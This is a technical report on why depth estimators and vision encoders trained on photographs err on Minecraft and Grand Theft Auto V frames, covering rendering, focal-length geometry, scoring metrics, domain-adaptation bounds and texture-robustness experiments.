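# Why vision models trained on photographs fail on game-rendered scenes, and what this does to agents that act on what they see

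## How game frames differ from photographs, and what a depth estimator does

Computer vision models extract information from images, such as what objects a scene contains, where they are, and how far away each surface is. Many of these models were trained on photographs. A video game frame is a rendered image, which a graphics program computes from a 3D description of a scene. Developers who build software agents for games, or who test robots and cars in simulators that run on game engines, often feed such frames to an existing vision model. The difference between the images a model was trained on and the images it receives in use is called the domain gap, and it is usually expected to reduce accuracy.

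This report examines whether vision models trained on photographs are less accurate on game frames, and whether agents that use these models to move, reach or aim misjudge distance as a result. Each question needs its own evidence, because a drop in accuracy may not change an agent's behaviour, for instance when the agent only needs to detect that a wall is close, and because agents also fail in games for reasons unrelated to vision.

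### How an engine draws a frame

A game engine, the software that runs and displays a game's world, stores surfaces as meshes of triangles whose corners have coordinates in a common space. To draw a frame, the engine uses the position, direction and field of view of a virtual camera to compute where each corner lands on the screen, then fills in the pixels each triangle covers. A pixel's colour starts from a texture, an image stretched over the surface, which the engine brightens or darkens according to the lights and shadows at that point. At 60 frames per second, the engine has under 17 milliseconds to draw each frame, so most games approximate their lighting heavily. Near the end, the engine applies effects to the whole frame, such as artificial motion blur, and it usually draws the on-screen interface on top.

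Several triangles often cover the same pixel. To keep only the nearest, the engine maintains a depth buffer, which holds one depth value per pixel. The values are not in metres, but the conversion is simple. In the textbook convention, with a nearest drawable distance n, a farthest drawable distance f and a stored value b between 0 and 1, the depth is

z = n·f / (f − b·(f − n)).

Games can therefore provide near-exact depth for every frame with little extra work, which makes them attractive for testing and training depth models. However, the buffer measures depth along the camera's forward axis, and the straight-line distance to a point 45° off that axis is 41% longer. Engines also commonly draw glass and water without writing to the buffer, so it holds the depth of whatever is behind them.

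### How a camera forms a photograph

A camera lens brings only some distances into sharp focus. It also bends straight lines slightly and adds coloured fringes and flare. The sensor collects light over an exposure time, so moving objects blur. The amount of light it records fluctuates at random (shot noise), and the electronics add further error (read noise). Many sensors read out row by row, which skews fast-moving objects (rolling shutter). Software then interpolates colours, suppresses noise, and sharpens and compresses the image. An ordinary photograph does not record distance, so researchers who need true depth must measure it separately, for example with a laser scanner or a depth camera.

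Renderers skip most of this chain. *Can Synthetic Data Overcome the Generalization Limits of AI-Based Flower and Pod Detection* (2026), a study of crop images, notes that a geometrically faithful render still lacks a sensor's shot and read noise. *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (Aljalbout, Xing and colleagues, 2026) describes simulators built for speed that assume an ideal pinhole camera and leave out flare, colour fringes and rolling shutter. Commercial games do imitate some lens effects, but they do so for appearance, and an artist's flare may not match that of any real lens.

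### Appearance, content and camera

*Self-Supervised Real-to-Sim Scene Generation* (2020) divides the domain gap into content and appearance. Content covers the number, class, placement, pose and scale of objects, and appearance covers texture, colour, lighting and reflectance. *CARLA2Real* (2024), a tool for making frames from the CARLA driving simulator look more real, uses the same division and credits it to NVIDIA. For depth, it helps to add a third category for the camera, which covers field of view, lens distortion and position. A rough way to tell camera differences from appearance differences is to check whether they move things in the image. A wider field of view does, because it shrinks every object. Noise and compression count as appearance because they change only pixel values.

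Minecraft, a game about digging and building in a world of cubes, differs from photographs in all these ways. Its standard textures have 16 by 16 coloured squares per block face, with hard edges and no noise. Nearly everything, including hills and trees, sits on a grid of one-metre blocks, and the animals are made of boxes. The game draws an item bar, a row of hearts, a crosshair and the player's hand over the scene. A depth estimator outputs a distance even for the item bar and hearts, which have no distance in the world. The default vertical field of view is 70°, compared with roughly 50° for the main camera of a typical phone held sideways, and it widens when the player sprints.

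Frames from *Grand Theft Auto V*, a crime game set in a fictional Los Angeles, are far closer to photographs. They show streets, cars, pedestrians and palm trees at believable sizes and in believable places. Researchers have taken depth data from the game for years, and *Monocular Depth Estimation from a Single Image* (Liu, Lyu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists two datasets drawn from it. The remaining differences from photographs are subtler. *Detection and Pose Estimation of flat, Texture-less Industry Objects on HoloLens* (2024) attributes the gap between renders and photographs to unrealistic materials, physically incorrect lighting and the placement of objects, all of which apply here to some degree. The default camera also floats behind the player's character, whose back fills part of the frame. The two games look so different that a result from one is weak evidence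 about the other, or about game frames in general.

### Depth from a single image

Monocular depth estimation is the task of predicting the distance at every pixel of a single image. The task has no unique solution. Wu, Nugent and colleagues (2025) point out in *Toward A Better Understanding of Monocular Depth Evaluation* that a scene can be a miniature replica of a larger, identical one, and that a drone in the sky may be large and far away or small and nearby. Models therefore rely on cues. *Towards Real-Time Monocular Depth Estimation for Robotics* (Dong, Garratt and colleagues, 2021) lists texture, occlusion, known object size, lighting, shading, haze and defocus. Current networks learn from large datasets how such cues relate to distance, so a domain gap between photographs and game frames could cause errors. A cube-shaped tree is a poor guide to size for a network trained only on real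 trees, and the developers or the player's settings determine where haze begins in a game.

Metric depth is depth in metres. Relative depth is known only up to an unknown scale, and sometimes an unknown offset as well. If only the scale is unknown, relative depth shows that a door is twice as far away as a chair, but not how far away either one is. Metric depth is harder to estimate, partly because different cameras can produce similar-looking images of scenes with different true depths. Liu and colleagues show this by rendering one room through several virtual cameras, two of which give similar-looking images despite having different positions and fields of view. A model that outputs metres therefore needs the focal length, which fixes the field of view for a given image size, or has to estimate it.

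### Scoring a depth map

Two measures dominate the literature. Absolute relative error, or AbsRel, averages the error at each pixel as a fraction of the true depth. For N pixels with predicted depths p and true depths d,

AbsRel = (1/N) Σ |p − d| / d,

and lower is better. Threshold accuracy, written δ₁, is the share of pixels where the larger of p/d and d/p is below 1.25, and higher is better.

Many evaluations align the predicted depth (p) with the true depth (d) before scoring. Scale-only alignment multiplies every predicted depth by one number, and *SpatialBench* (2026) uses the median of d/p over the image. Scale-and-shift alignment also adds an offset. *OpenDepth* (2026) fits the scale and offset by least squares to inverse depth (1/d), then converts the result back to depth.

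Take three pixels with true depths of 2, 4 and 10 m, and three faulty predictions. Each cell gives AbsRel, then threshold accuracy.

| Predicted depths (m) | No alignment | Scale only | Scale and shift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3, 6, 15 (all 1.5 times too far) | 0.50, 0% | 0, 100% | 0, 100% |
| 1.67, 2.86, 5 (0.1 added to each inverse depth) | 0.32, 33% | 0.16, 67% | 0, 100% |
| 4, 2, 10 (the two nearest swapped) | 0.50, 33% | 0.50, 33% | 0.55, 0% |

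In the top row the errors are 1, 2 and 5 m, each half of the true depth, so AbsRel is 0.50. Every ratio of predicted to true depth is 1.5, so no pixel passes the threshold. Multiplying the predictions by two thirds corrects them all. No alignment can correct the swapped pixels in the bottom row. The scale-and-shift fit makes AbsRel worse there, because it minimises error in inverse depth while AbsRel measures error in depth.

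The top row is the most worrying case for an agent. Its aligned score is perfect, but an agent acting on the raw prediction would expect an obstacle at 3 m and walk into it at 2 m. Alignment also requires the true depth, which a deployed agent does not have. *A Dataset and Benchmark for End-of-Life Desktop Disassembly* (2026), which tests depth models on photographs of old computers, reports that errors fall substantially after scale alignment but cautions that this does not show a model can recover metric scale unaided.

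Scores with the same name may not be comparable, either. Wu and colleagues warn that the metrics behind them can differ in alignment, and the formula for AbsRel also varies. Dong and colleagues divide by the estimated depth, which would turn the 0.50 in the top row into 0.33.

Scale errors are common on photographs too. *What the Averages Hide* (Jiang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 recent metric depth models on 4,406 images of everyday real scenes, running some models both with and without the true focal length, for 18 evaluations in total. An image counted as a failure when fewer than half of its pixels came within a factor of 1.25 of the true depth. Even the best evaluation failed on 7.7% of images. Across all the evaluations, 78.8% of failures had sound structure and were wrong only in scale. Scale error also varied with content. In paired shots of the same table, empty and with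 objects on it, adding the objects reduced the average scale error of 10 of the 11 models. So if a model places a Minecraft cliff at one and a half times its true distance, that alone is not evidence of a domain gap, because the model may make similar errors on photographs of bare tables. Identifying a gap requires comparing the model's errors on game frames with its errors on photographs.

### Agents, and the direction of transfer

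An embodied agent chooses actions in a physical or virtual space based on what it observes there. RIG (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) is a Minecraft agent that takes in game frames and uses a single network to produce written reasoning, low-level actions and a prediction of the next frame. It does not compute an explicit depth map. Any information such an agent picks up about distance is implicit in the vectors that its image encoder produces from each frame.

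Agent builders often use a frozen encoder, a pretrained one that stays unchanged while the rest of the agent learns. The alternative is fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on a smaller, more specific dataset. The Minecraft agent VistaWise, for example, uses a fine-tuned object detector. A zero-shot test evaluates a model on a dataset from which it had no training examples.

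Applying a model trained on real data to simulated or rendered input is real-to-sim transfer. The opposite, sim-to-real, has received far more study, because simulation is a cheap place to train robots that must later work in the world. (Aljalbout and colleagues, like many roboticists, use "real-to-sim" for something else: building a simulation out of real-world data.)

Sim-to-real research can suggest where models trained on photographs might fail on game frames, but it cannot replace tests on those frames, because the same difference between renders and photographs can have different effects in each direction. *Depth Anything V2* (Yang, Kang and colleagues, 2024) reports that rendered images are too "clean" in colour and too "ordered" in layout, and that they cover a limited range of scenes. Models trained only on renders gave wrong depths for clouds and a human head in real photographs,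 since these were rare or missing in the training images. In the other direction, millions of varied photographs include plenty of clean, orderly images, so a model trained on them may handle a tidy *Grand Theft Auto V* street but may struggle with Minecraft's cubes. Freezing an encoder pretrained on photographs may also have the opposite effect in games. It is a known technique in sim-to-real work, where it preserves features that suit the real test images, but in a game it preserves features that suit images the agent will never receive.

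"Trained on photographs" still describes many object detectors and image encoders, but it no longer describes several leading depth estimators. Yang and colleagues trained their largest model only on rendered images, then used it to label the photographs from which the released models learned. *Depth Anything 3* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2025) also relies on a teacher model trained only on synthetic data. *Depth Pro 2* (Hu, Mihajlovic and colleagues, 2026) lists 19 training datasets, 17 of them synthetic. The *Depth Pro 2* system needs a focal length to produce depths in metres, and when the image file doesn't supply one, a separate network trained on about 92 million Flickr photographs estimates it. Game screenshots normally come without camera data, so unless the user enters the game's field of view by hand, the metric scale will depend on that network.

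## What theory predicts: geometry and error bounds

The focal length matters because a camera records only the ratio of an object's size to its distance. A model that uses the wrong field of view for a game frame will therefore misplace everything in it by a calculable factor. Learning theory covers the domain gap more broadly, but it gives only an upper limit on the error, and for game frames that limit is often too loose to use.

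### Why one image does not fix distance

In an ideal pinhole camera, which is also how most game engines model their virtual camera, all light passes through a single point. An object of height H at depth Z and its image of height h form similar triangles on either side of that point, so h/f = H/Z, where f is the focal length. Rearranging gives

Z = f·H / h.

When h is in pixels, f is too. For a frame N pixels high with a vertical field of view θ, f = (N/2) / tan(θ/2), so a wider view means a shorter focal length.

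The image supplies only h. If H is unknown, the scale of the scene is ambiguous, as with the miniature replica, because doubling every length in the scene doubles both H and Z and leaves h unchanged.

An unknown focal length f causes a further ambiguity. *Metric3D* (Yin, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) shows that a camera with twice the focal length, placed twice as far from an object, records it at the same size. The match is not exact across a whole scene. If two identical chairs stand one behind the other, 2 m apart, the near chair looks 1.5 times as tall as the far one when the camera is 4 m from the near chair, but only 1.25 times as tall when it is 8 m away. A picture therefore contains some evidence of its focal length. Yin and colleagues nonetheless consider existing methods of estimating it from one image too inaccurate, and they assume that the user supplies it.

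*Towards Robust Monocular Depth Estimation* (Ranftl, Lasinger et al., 2019) describes estimating depth from a single image as "heavily underconstrained". An estimator has to use regularities in its training data to fill in what the image leaves out, for instance that doors are about 2 m high and that most pictures have a phone-like field of view. Its accuracy therefore depends on that data. The survey *Deep Learning-based Depth Estimation Methods from Monocular Image and Videos* (Rajapaksha, Sohel et al., 2024) reports that models usually lose accuracy on kinds of images they have not seen.

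A game can break either regularity. An ordinary Minecraft oak is about 6 m tall, while a real one can easily reach 18 m. If a network assigns the Minecraft oak a height of 18 m, H is three times too large, and the network estimates that a tree 10 m away is 30 m away.

Even when H and f are right, precision falls quickly with distance for any model that relies on a single block's height in the image. In a 360-pixel-high Minecraft frame, a one-pixel error in h changes the estimated distance to a one-metre block by about 6 cm when the block is 4 m away, and by about 6 m when it is 40 m away.

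### Distance from the ground

The ground offers a way to do without H. Take a level camera at height c above flat ground. A ground point at depth Z lies c below the camera's axis, so it appears v = f·c/Z pixels below the horizon, which gives

Z = f·c / v.

This works for anything standing on the ground, whatever its size, as long as the estimator can find the point of contact. A network could plausibly learn this shortcut, and Rajapaksha and colleagues cite an experiment in which networks relied on vertical position rather than object size. If the camera tilts down by an angle φ, the right-hand side must be divided by cos φ. Omitting this correction at a tilt of 30° makes the estimate 13% too short.

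The formula replaces one unknown, H, with another, c. A standing Minecraft player's eyes are 1.62 m above the ground, which is close to the height of a hand-held camera. If the player climbs onto a one-metre block, the ground 4 m away appears 168 pixels below the horizon, and a model that still uses a height of 1.62 m places it at 2.5 m. If the same model also uses a 50° field of view when the true one is 70°, its estimate is 3.7 m, because the two errors nearly cancel. Accurate distance estimates on a few frames are therefore weak evidence that a model is using the correct camera height and field of view.

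Minecraft's stepped hills violate the flat-ground condition, and a tree's canopy has no point of contact with the ground. In *Grand Theft Auto V*, the camera sits behind the character, so even a perfect depth map gives distances from the camera, while an agent deciding whether the character can touch something needs distances from the character.

### A Minecraft block 4 m away

The Minecraft agent RIG receives frames of 640 by 360 pixels with a 70° field of view, and Zhao and colleagues do not specify whether that angle is vertical or horizontal. Sportskeeda, a gaming news site, quotes the Minecraft Wiki as defining the setting in degrees of vertical vision, before effects such as sprinting. On that convention,

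f = 180 / tan 35° ≈ 257 pixels.

A one-metre block 4 m away is then 257 × 1 / 4 ≈ 64 pixels tall. A model that uses the focal length for a phone-like vertical field of view of 50° has f = 180 / tan 25° ≈ 386 pixels. Even if it correctly estimates the block's height as one metre, it places the block 386 × 1 / 64 ≈ 6 m away.

The convention affects the direction of the error as well as its size. If the 70° were horizontal, f would be 457 pixels, and the same model would place the block too near, at 3.4 m.

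Whether the error matters depends on the player's reach. The release notes for the Minecraft version that made reach adjustable give a default of 4.5 m for blocks and 3 m for animals and other entities. RIG runs on an older version, 1.16.5, which has the same block reach built in. Ronlab Wiki's *Interaction range* lists 5 m for blocks in Creative mode and in Bedrock Edition with a keyboard, mouse or controller. The game measures reach from the player's eye along the line of sight. At the crosshair, this line is the camera's forward axis, so the depth estimate there needs no conversion.

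| True distance (m) | Block height (pixels) | Estimate with a 50° view (m) | Truly within 4.5 m | Estimated within 4.5 m |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 103 | 3.8 | yes | yes |
| 3.5 | 73 | 5.3 | yes | no |
| 4 | 64 | 6.0 | yes | no |
| 6 | 43 | 9.0 | no | no |

So an agent that compared this estimate with the reach distance would wrongly treat the block at 4 m as out of reach, along with every other block between 3 and 4.5 m away. It would judge all other blocks correctly.

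On open ground the mistake matters little, because the agent walks forward about a metre and starts digging once the estimate drops below 4.5 m. The mistake is more serious if there is lava between the agent and the block. An agent may also not need the estimate at all. According to Ronlab Wiki, Java Edition draws a wireframe around a targeted block once it is within reach, so an agent could learn to wait for the outline. A rule in pixels would work too, such as digging when the block is at least 57 pixels tall, but it would be valid for only one field of view. The agent VistaWise uses pixel thresholds.

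Even the right setting may become wrong during an episode. If sprinting widens the view from 70° to 80°, a model that still uses a focal length of 257 pixels places the block at 4.8 m, just beyond reach.

Assuming too narrow a field of view always makes objects seem too far away, so it cannot explain cases where a model underestimates distance. Zhao and colleagues present one such case, in which GPT-4o, a general-purpose model from OpenAI, underestimated the distance to a tree and attacked too early.

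### What rescaling repairs

In the block example, every predicted depth in the frame is too large by the same factor. If the true focal length is f and the model uses f′, that factor is f′/f, here 1.5, and multiplying by f/f′ corrects every depth. A builder can calculate the correction from the game's settings if the model's assumed focal length is known, or from one known distance, such as the height of the player's eyes above the ground.

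Yin and colleagues built this correction into training. They chose a standard focal length, fᶜ, and multiplied the true depths of each training image by fᶜ/f, as though one camera had taken all the pictures. After prediction, the user multiplies by f/fᶜ to return to metres. With a standard focal length of 1,000 pixels, the network should output 15.6 m for the Minecraft block. Multiplying by 257/1,000 gives 4 m, but a user who enters 386 by mistake gets 6 m again. The method let them train on more than 8 million images from over 10,000 cameras. Its successor, *Metric3Dv2* (2024), corrects depth but not surface normals, the directions in which surfaces face, because enlarging a scene does not turn its surfaces. An agent that only needs to tell floor from wall can therefore work without the scale.

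Resizing or cropping the frames can reintroduce the error. Shrinking a frame to half its height halves f in pixels, and squeezing a wide frame into a square gives it different horizontal and vertical focal lengths. Cropping narrows the field of view but leaves f unchanged, so recalculating f from the original field of view and the cropped height gives the wrong value.

Rescaling cannot repair a wrong depth order, as with the swapped pixels in the earlier scoring example. Suppose the network again places the oak at 30 m when it is 10 m away, but correctly places a cow of realistic size at 12 m. The network now has the cow in front of the tree. Multiplying both depths by the same positive number, or adding the same offset to both, cannot change their order, and the same holds for inverse depth. A negative multiplier would correct this pair but reverse every pair that was right. Multiplying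 by one third corrects the tree's depth but puts the cow at 4 m, so an agent hunting the cow would now have the wrong distance to it.

Models of relative depth do not predict scale. Ranftl and colleagues align scale and shift before computing the training loss, so their network is not penalised for a wrong scale. This let them train on sources such as 3D films, which have no depth in metres. Such models avoid the focal-length error because they do not predict depth in metres, but they can still get depth order and shape wrong.

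### An upper limit on error in a new domain

These formulas do not cover how a network responds to square leaves or missing sensor noise. Learning theory treats such differences in general terms. Its best-known result is an inequality that Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved for binary classification, where each answer is yes or no. A suitable question would be whether the surface at the centre of a frame is within 4.5 m. The source domain S consists of the photographs the model learned from, and the target domain T consists of the game frames. For any model m in a given family, such as all the possible settings of one network's weights,

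e_T(m) ≤ e_S(m) + ½·d(S, T) + λ.

- e_T(m) is the target error, the probability that m answers wrongly on a random game frame.
- e_S(m) is the source error, the same probability for photographs.
- d(S, T) is a divergence between the domains. Take two models from the family and compare how often they disagree on photographs with how often they disagree on game frames. The divergence is twice the largest difference that any pair of models produces, so it lies between 0 and 2.
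- λ is the error of the best joint model, the one with the lowest combined error on both domains. It is the sum of that model's source error and target error.

The proof compares m with the best joint model, m\*. When m is wrong on a game frame, either m\* is wrong too or the two disagree, so the target error of m is at most the target error of m\* plus their rate of disagreement on game frames. By the definition of d, this disagreement rate is at most ½·d higher than the rate on photographs. On photographs, the two can disagree only where one of them is wrong, so their disagreement rate there is at most the sum of their source errors. Combining these bounds gives the inequality.

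For a model that is wrong on 5% of photographs, with a divergence of 0.2 and a λ of 3%, the limit on the target error is 5 + 10 + 3 = 18%, where the 10 is half the divergence as a percentage. The actual error could be anywhere from zero to 18%. If the divergence is 1.9 instead, the limit is 5 + 95 + 3 = 103%, which rules out nothing.

Minecraft is probably close to that second case. Ben-David and colleagues show how to estimate a simpler version of the divergence without any labels, by training a classifier to tell the two domains apart. The better the classifier does, the larger the divergence. A flexible image network could separate Minecraft frames from photographs almost perfectly. If the family contains such a classifier, ½·d is close to 1 and the bound allows any error rate. Frames from *Grand Theft Auto V* are harder to tell from photographs by eye, but a trained classifier may still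 separate them.

The full theorem adds a term for the error in estimating the divergence from a finite sample. This term grows with the family's VC dimension, the largest number of inputs that the family can label in every possible way. With a VC dimension of one million and a million frames from each domain, the term alone is about 21, while an error rate cannot exceed 1. Modern networks often have far more than a million weights, so the formula is unlikely to give a usable bound.

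The theorem therefore allows for failure but does not predict it. A large divergence means that some pair of models in the family behaves very differently in the two domains, but the trained model may not be one of them. For example, a network that had learned only the ground formula, with the correct focal length and camera height, would give the same answer whether the grass was a photograph or a grid of coloured squares, even though the divergence for its family may be close to 2. *A review of domain adaptation without target labels* (2019) states only that there are "no guarantees" that the source model will do well when the joint error is too large.

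The bound also adds the same amount to the source error for real-to-sim and sim-to-real transfer, because swapping S and T leaves d and λ unchanged. If one direction is harder in practice, these two terms cannot explain the difference.

The theorem as proved covers yes-or-no labels, so it does not apply to depth, which is a number. *Domain Adaptation* (Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh, 2009) introduced a "discrepancy distance" that extends the approach to other ways of measuring error. The usual depth scores still fit badly, because the proof above depends on the triangle inequality, which says that the error between a prediction and the truth can be no more than the sum of the errors from the prediction to some third value and from that value to the truth. Absolute error in metres satisfies this, but AbsRel does not. For a prediction of 10 m, a true depth of 1 m and an intermediate value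 of 5 m, the direct relative error is 9, while the two steps add up to 1 + 4 = 5. A bound on one measure of depth error therefore does not automatically bound the score that papers report.

### Changed images or a changed relation between image and depth

Two things can go wrong when a model moves to a new domain. The images may change while the correct answer for any given image stays the same, which statisticians call covariate shift, or the correct answer for the same image may change. Ben-David and colleagues prove an earlier version of their bound with a separate term for each. In the slides for *Lecture 2*, Tian (2024) labels the corresponding terms "covariate shift" and "posterior drift".

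Most appearance differences look like covariate shift. Replacing a photographed brick wall with a flat texture makes the image less familiar but doesn't change the distance to the wall. A difference in field of view, however, can change the correct distance for the same image. Suppose a plain one-metre cube appears 64 pixels tall both in a photograph with a 50° view, where it is 6 m away, and in a game frame with a 70° view, where it is 4 m away. If the two images look the same, no model that receives only the image can predict both distances correctly, and λ is large regardless of the amount of training data. Adding the focal length to the input removes the conflict, because an image and its focal length together have the same correct answer in both domains. The correction in *Metric3D* has the same effect.

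Making Minecraft frames look more like photographs should therefore reduce errors that come from unfamiliar textures, but the block's estimated distance should stay at 6 m because the field of view does not change. The estimate could even get worse if the blocky textures were the network's only cue for distinguishing game frames from photographs.

Covariate shift alone guarantees very little about error on the target, even though the correct labels stay the same. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) gives an example with evenly spaced points on a line, alternating between source and target. Every source point has the label 0 and every target point the label 1. Each available model picks a cut-off and answers 1 to the left of it and 0 to the right. Covariate shift holds because no point belongs to both domains, so no label has changed. With enough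 points, the divergence is also tiny, because the domains interleave so closely. Yet a model that is perfect on the source answers 0 almost everywhere, so it gets nearly every target point wrong. The model fails because no single cut-off works well on both domains.

The paper also proves that without labelled examples from the target domain, no learning method is guaranteed to succeed given only covariate shift and a small divergence, or only covariate shift and a good joint model. These are worst-case results, so they do not show that a particular depth estimator will fail in a particular game.

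One common remedy for covariate shift is to give more weight to the training examples that most resemble the target. *Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) notes that this cannot be used when the source data does not cover the target, which is typical of high-dimensional data such as images. For example, reweighting photographs cannot make up for the absence of anything like *Minecraft*'s landscape of one-metre cubes. Reweighting may work somewhat better for *Grand Theft Auto V*, whose scenes look fairly similar to photographs of Los Angeles streets.

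Unlabelled frames can show that the images have changed, but not whether the relation between image and depth has changed too. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) notes that estimating the joint-error term usually requires some labelled target data. In a game, the depth buffer supplies these labels, and a researcher who has them can measure the target error directly and doesn't need the bound.

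## Controlled experiments: which image properties the models depend on

A game frame differs from a photograph in texture, layout and camera at once, so a model's error on game frames does not show which difference caused it. To separate these causes, researchers change one property of an image, hold the others as constant as they can, and record how the model's output changes. So far they have mostly used edited photographs and purpose-made renders instead of frames from commercial games, so applying their results to Minecraft or *Grand Theft Auto V* requires inference.

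### Texture and shape in image classifiers

The best-known experiment concerns object recognition, not depth. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, made 1,280 images in which shape and texture conflicted, such as a cat with the skin of an elephant. They used style transfer, an algorithm that repaints one image with the surface patterns of another. They showed the results to human volunteers and to four convolutional neural networks (CNNs), which build up their output from small patches of the image. All four had learned from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The score was the shape bias,

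shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers),

so an answer of "truck" for the elephant-skinned cat does not count at all.

The volunteers scored 95.9%. ResNet-50, a widely used CNN, scored 22.1%, and the highest of the four networks scored 42.9%. Retraining ResNet-50 on ImageNet photographs repainted in the styles of random paintings, so that texture no longer predicted the label, raised its shape bias to 81%. The preference for texture therefore came at least partly from the training images.

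Changing textures also made recognition much worse. The ordinary ResNet-50 included the correct label in its top five guesses for 92.9% of normal ImageNet images, but for only 16.4% of the repainted ones. Game textures are usually much closer to photographs than oil paintings are, so this figure doesn't predict accuracy on games.

Newer models tend to favour shape more. *Scaling Vision Transformers to 22 Billion Parameters* (Djolonga, Mustafa and colleagues, 2023) reported the closest match to people's preference for shape up to that time. *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?* (2024) found shape biases of 52.9% to 73.8% in models that answer questions about images, and about 60% in a version of CLIP, an image encoder that many of them contain. But in *Language Guidance for Supervised Vision Training* (2026), standard encoders still relied mainly on texture, while encoders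 trained with language as an extra signal relied more on shape.

Several studies dispute the measure. In the original images, the conflicting texture covers the background as well as the object. *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025) found that removing the texture from the background raised the scores of ordinary networks about as much as training on stylised images did. *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026) shows examples where the supposed texture still contains outlines of the object it came from. *A Developmentally-Inspired Examination of Shape versus Texture Bias in Machines* (Tartaglini, Vong and Lake, 2022) found that networks preferred shape when tested with a procedure closer to the one psychologists use with children.

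In *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025) weakened one cue at a time instead of setting cues against each other. ResNet-50 kept 80% of its accuracy when a smoothing filter weakened the texture, but only 28% when they disrupted local shape by cutting each image into a 6 by 6 grid and shuffling the pieces. They conclude that such networks depend mainly on local shape. But the two changes were not equally strong, since by their measurements the filter left about half of the texture and the shuffling left less than a fifth of the shape.

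In the same tests, CLIP kept 95% and 76% of its accuracy, very close to the human figures of 98% and 76%. An agent with a frozen CLIP encoder may therefore recognise objects well in a game with smooth, plain surfaces. Minecraft is harder to predict because its textures are coarse and its animals are box-shaped, which is different from having their parts shuffled.

### Texture, materials and painted relief in depth estimation

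The texture of a lawn or a tiled floor looks finer with distance. Depth estimators can use this cue, which classifiers don't need, so the classification results don't show whether changed textures cause depth errors.

In an early test, van Dijk and de Croon (*How do neural networks see depth in single images?*, 2019) altered test images from KITTI, a set of street scenes photographed from a moving car, and ran them through MonoDepth, a network trained on KITTI. Its relative depth error (AbsRel) was 0.124 on the original images and hardly changed in greyscale (0.130) or with false colours (0.128). The error rose to 0.244 when every object was filled with the average colour for its class, and threshold accuracy fell from 84% to 69%. Unrealistic flat colours raised the error less, to 0.192, so contrast between neighbouring regions may matter more than the right colour. For a network like this,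 a game's odd palette would probably matter little, but large untextured surfaces could matter a lot.

In *A Study on the Generality of Neural Network Structures*, Bae, Hwang and Im (2023) compared many network designs, again trained only on KITTI. Their own network, MonoFormer, combines a CNN with a transformer, which relates distant parts of an image to each other. Its AbsRel was 0.104 on ordinary KITTI images, 0.140 on versions filtered to look like watercolours, 0.151 on pencil sketches and 0.175 after style transfer. Monodepth2, a pure CNN, reached 0.247 after style transfer. A variant of MonoFormer with a transformer that emphasises nearby regions did almost as badly, at 0.242, so transformers are not always more robust. Style transfer also disturbs edges, so damaged shapes may explain part of the increase.

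Current models learn from much more varied images than those in KITTI. Nugent, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Robustness of Monocular Depth Estimation with Procedural Scene Perturbations*, tested nine current models on renders from Infinigen, a program that generates 3D scenes from random parameters. They could replace every material in a scene, or change only the lights, without moving anything. They made 13,693 variations of 38 scenes, each with a main object such as a chair, a desk or a fish.

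For each variation, the researchers aligned the predicted depth to the true depth of the main object alone, then computed AbsRel on that object. Instability measures how much this error varied between versions of a scene. The table averages results over the five models scored with both kinds of alignment. Each cell gives average error, then instability. The paper gives no unit for AbsRel, but the values appear to be percentages.

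| What changed | Scale and shift | Scale only |
|---|---|---|
| Focal length | 1.74, 0.50 | 3.53, 1.17 |
| Camera roll | 1.94, 0.39 | 3.93, 1.64 |
| Camera pan or tilt | 1.55, 0.32 | 3.12, 1.08 |
| All materials | 1.58, 0.38 | 3.46, 1.77 |
| Lighting | 1.57, 0.18 | 3.09, 0.92 |
| Bars in front of the object | 1.81, 0.34 | 3.00, 0.93 |
| Object's shape | 1.55, 0.38 | 3.06, 1.05 |

Lighting had little effect, even with strong shadows. New materials, such as floor tiles on a chair, made the error about twice as unstable as new lighting did. After scale-and-shift alignment, the average error was almost the same for both, so the new materials made some predictions worse and others better. With scale-only alignment, which hides less of the error, material changes caused more instability than any other change. A game with strange materials might therefore give an agent erratic distances even if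 the average error looks acceptable.

The errors were small even though none of the nine models had been trained on Infinigen scenes. This is some evidence that current models can recover an object's shape from rendered images, although aligning to a single object makes the task easier.

Game artists often paint relief onto flat surfaces. Minecraft's cobblestones and bookshelves, for example, are flat squares with painted shading. *The 3D Mirage* (Nguyen, Xu and Huang, 2025) tested depth models on a more extreme version of this, using 468 photographs of street art, murals and advertisements that look three-dimensional. Its score measures how sharply the predicted surface bends inside the painted area, so a flat prediction scores close to zero. In a control test, the illusion scored about 861 and an edited version of the scene without it scored about 54, so the painted pattern must have caused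 most of the false relief. Every model tested was affected, including Depth Anything V2, Depth Pro and Marigold. The score does not give the height of a false bump in metres, because it is calculated after rescaling the depths within each painted area.

The surroundings also affected depth predictions. In one road scene with a street painting, Depth Anything V2 predicted a flat road from the full image but a solid obstacle from a crop of the painted part. When a Minecraft agent digs a tunnel, one or two block faces can fill most of its view, so its frames may resemble the crop more than the full image. But ordinary cobblestone is a much weaker illusion than street art and may not fool the models at all.

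In *3D Visual Illusion Depth Estimation*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) built a dataset of illusions that includes printed pictures, video screens and mirrors. They measured the true depth of 72 real scenes with a laser-based camera. Nguyen and colleagues report that Depth Pro had an absolute relative error (AbsRel) of 0.28 on the illusions in these scenes, or 0.09 after scale-and-shift alignment. Most of its raw error therefore came from scale or offset, not from false relief. RAFT-Stereo, which compares the views of two cameras, scored 0.04. An agent in a game could get a second view by stepping sideways, which would help because painted relief does not shift as real relief would.

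### Ground contact, size and unfamiliar objects

Van Dijk and de Croon tested whether MonoDepth judged distance by an object's apparent size or by where it touched the ground in the image. They cut cars out of KITTI images and pasted them into other KITTI images at up to three times their original distance. In the control images, the car both shrank and moved towards the horizon, as a real car would, and the estimates stayed close to the correct distance. When the car moved towards the horizon but kept its size, the estimates still followed the change in distance, but they were slightly too high and more scattered. When the car shrank but its wheels stayed at the same height in the image, the estimate did not change.

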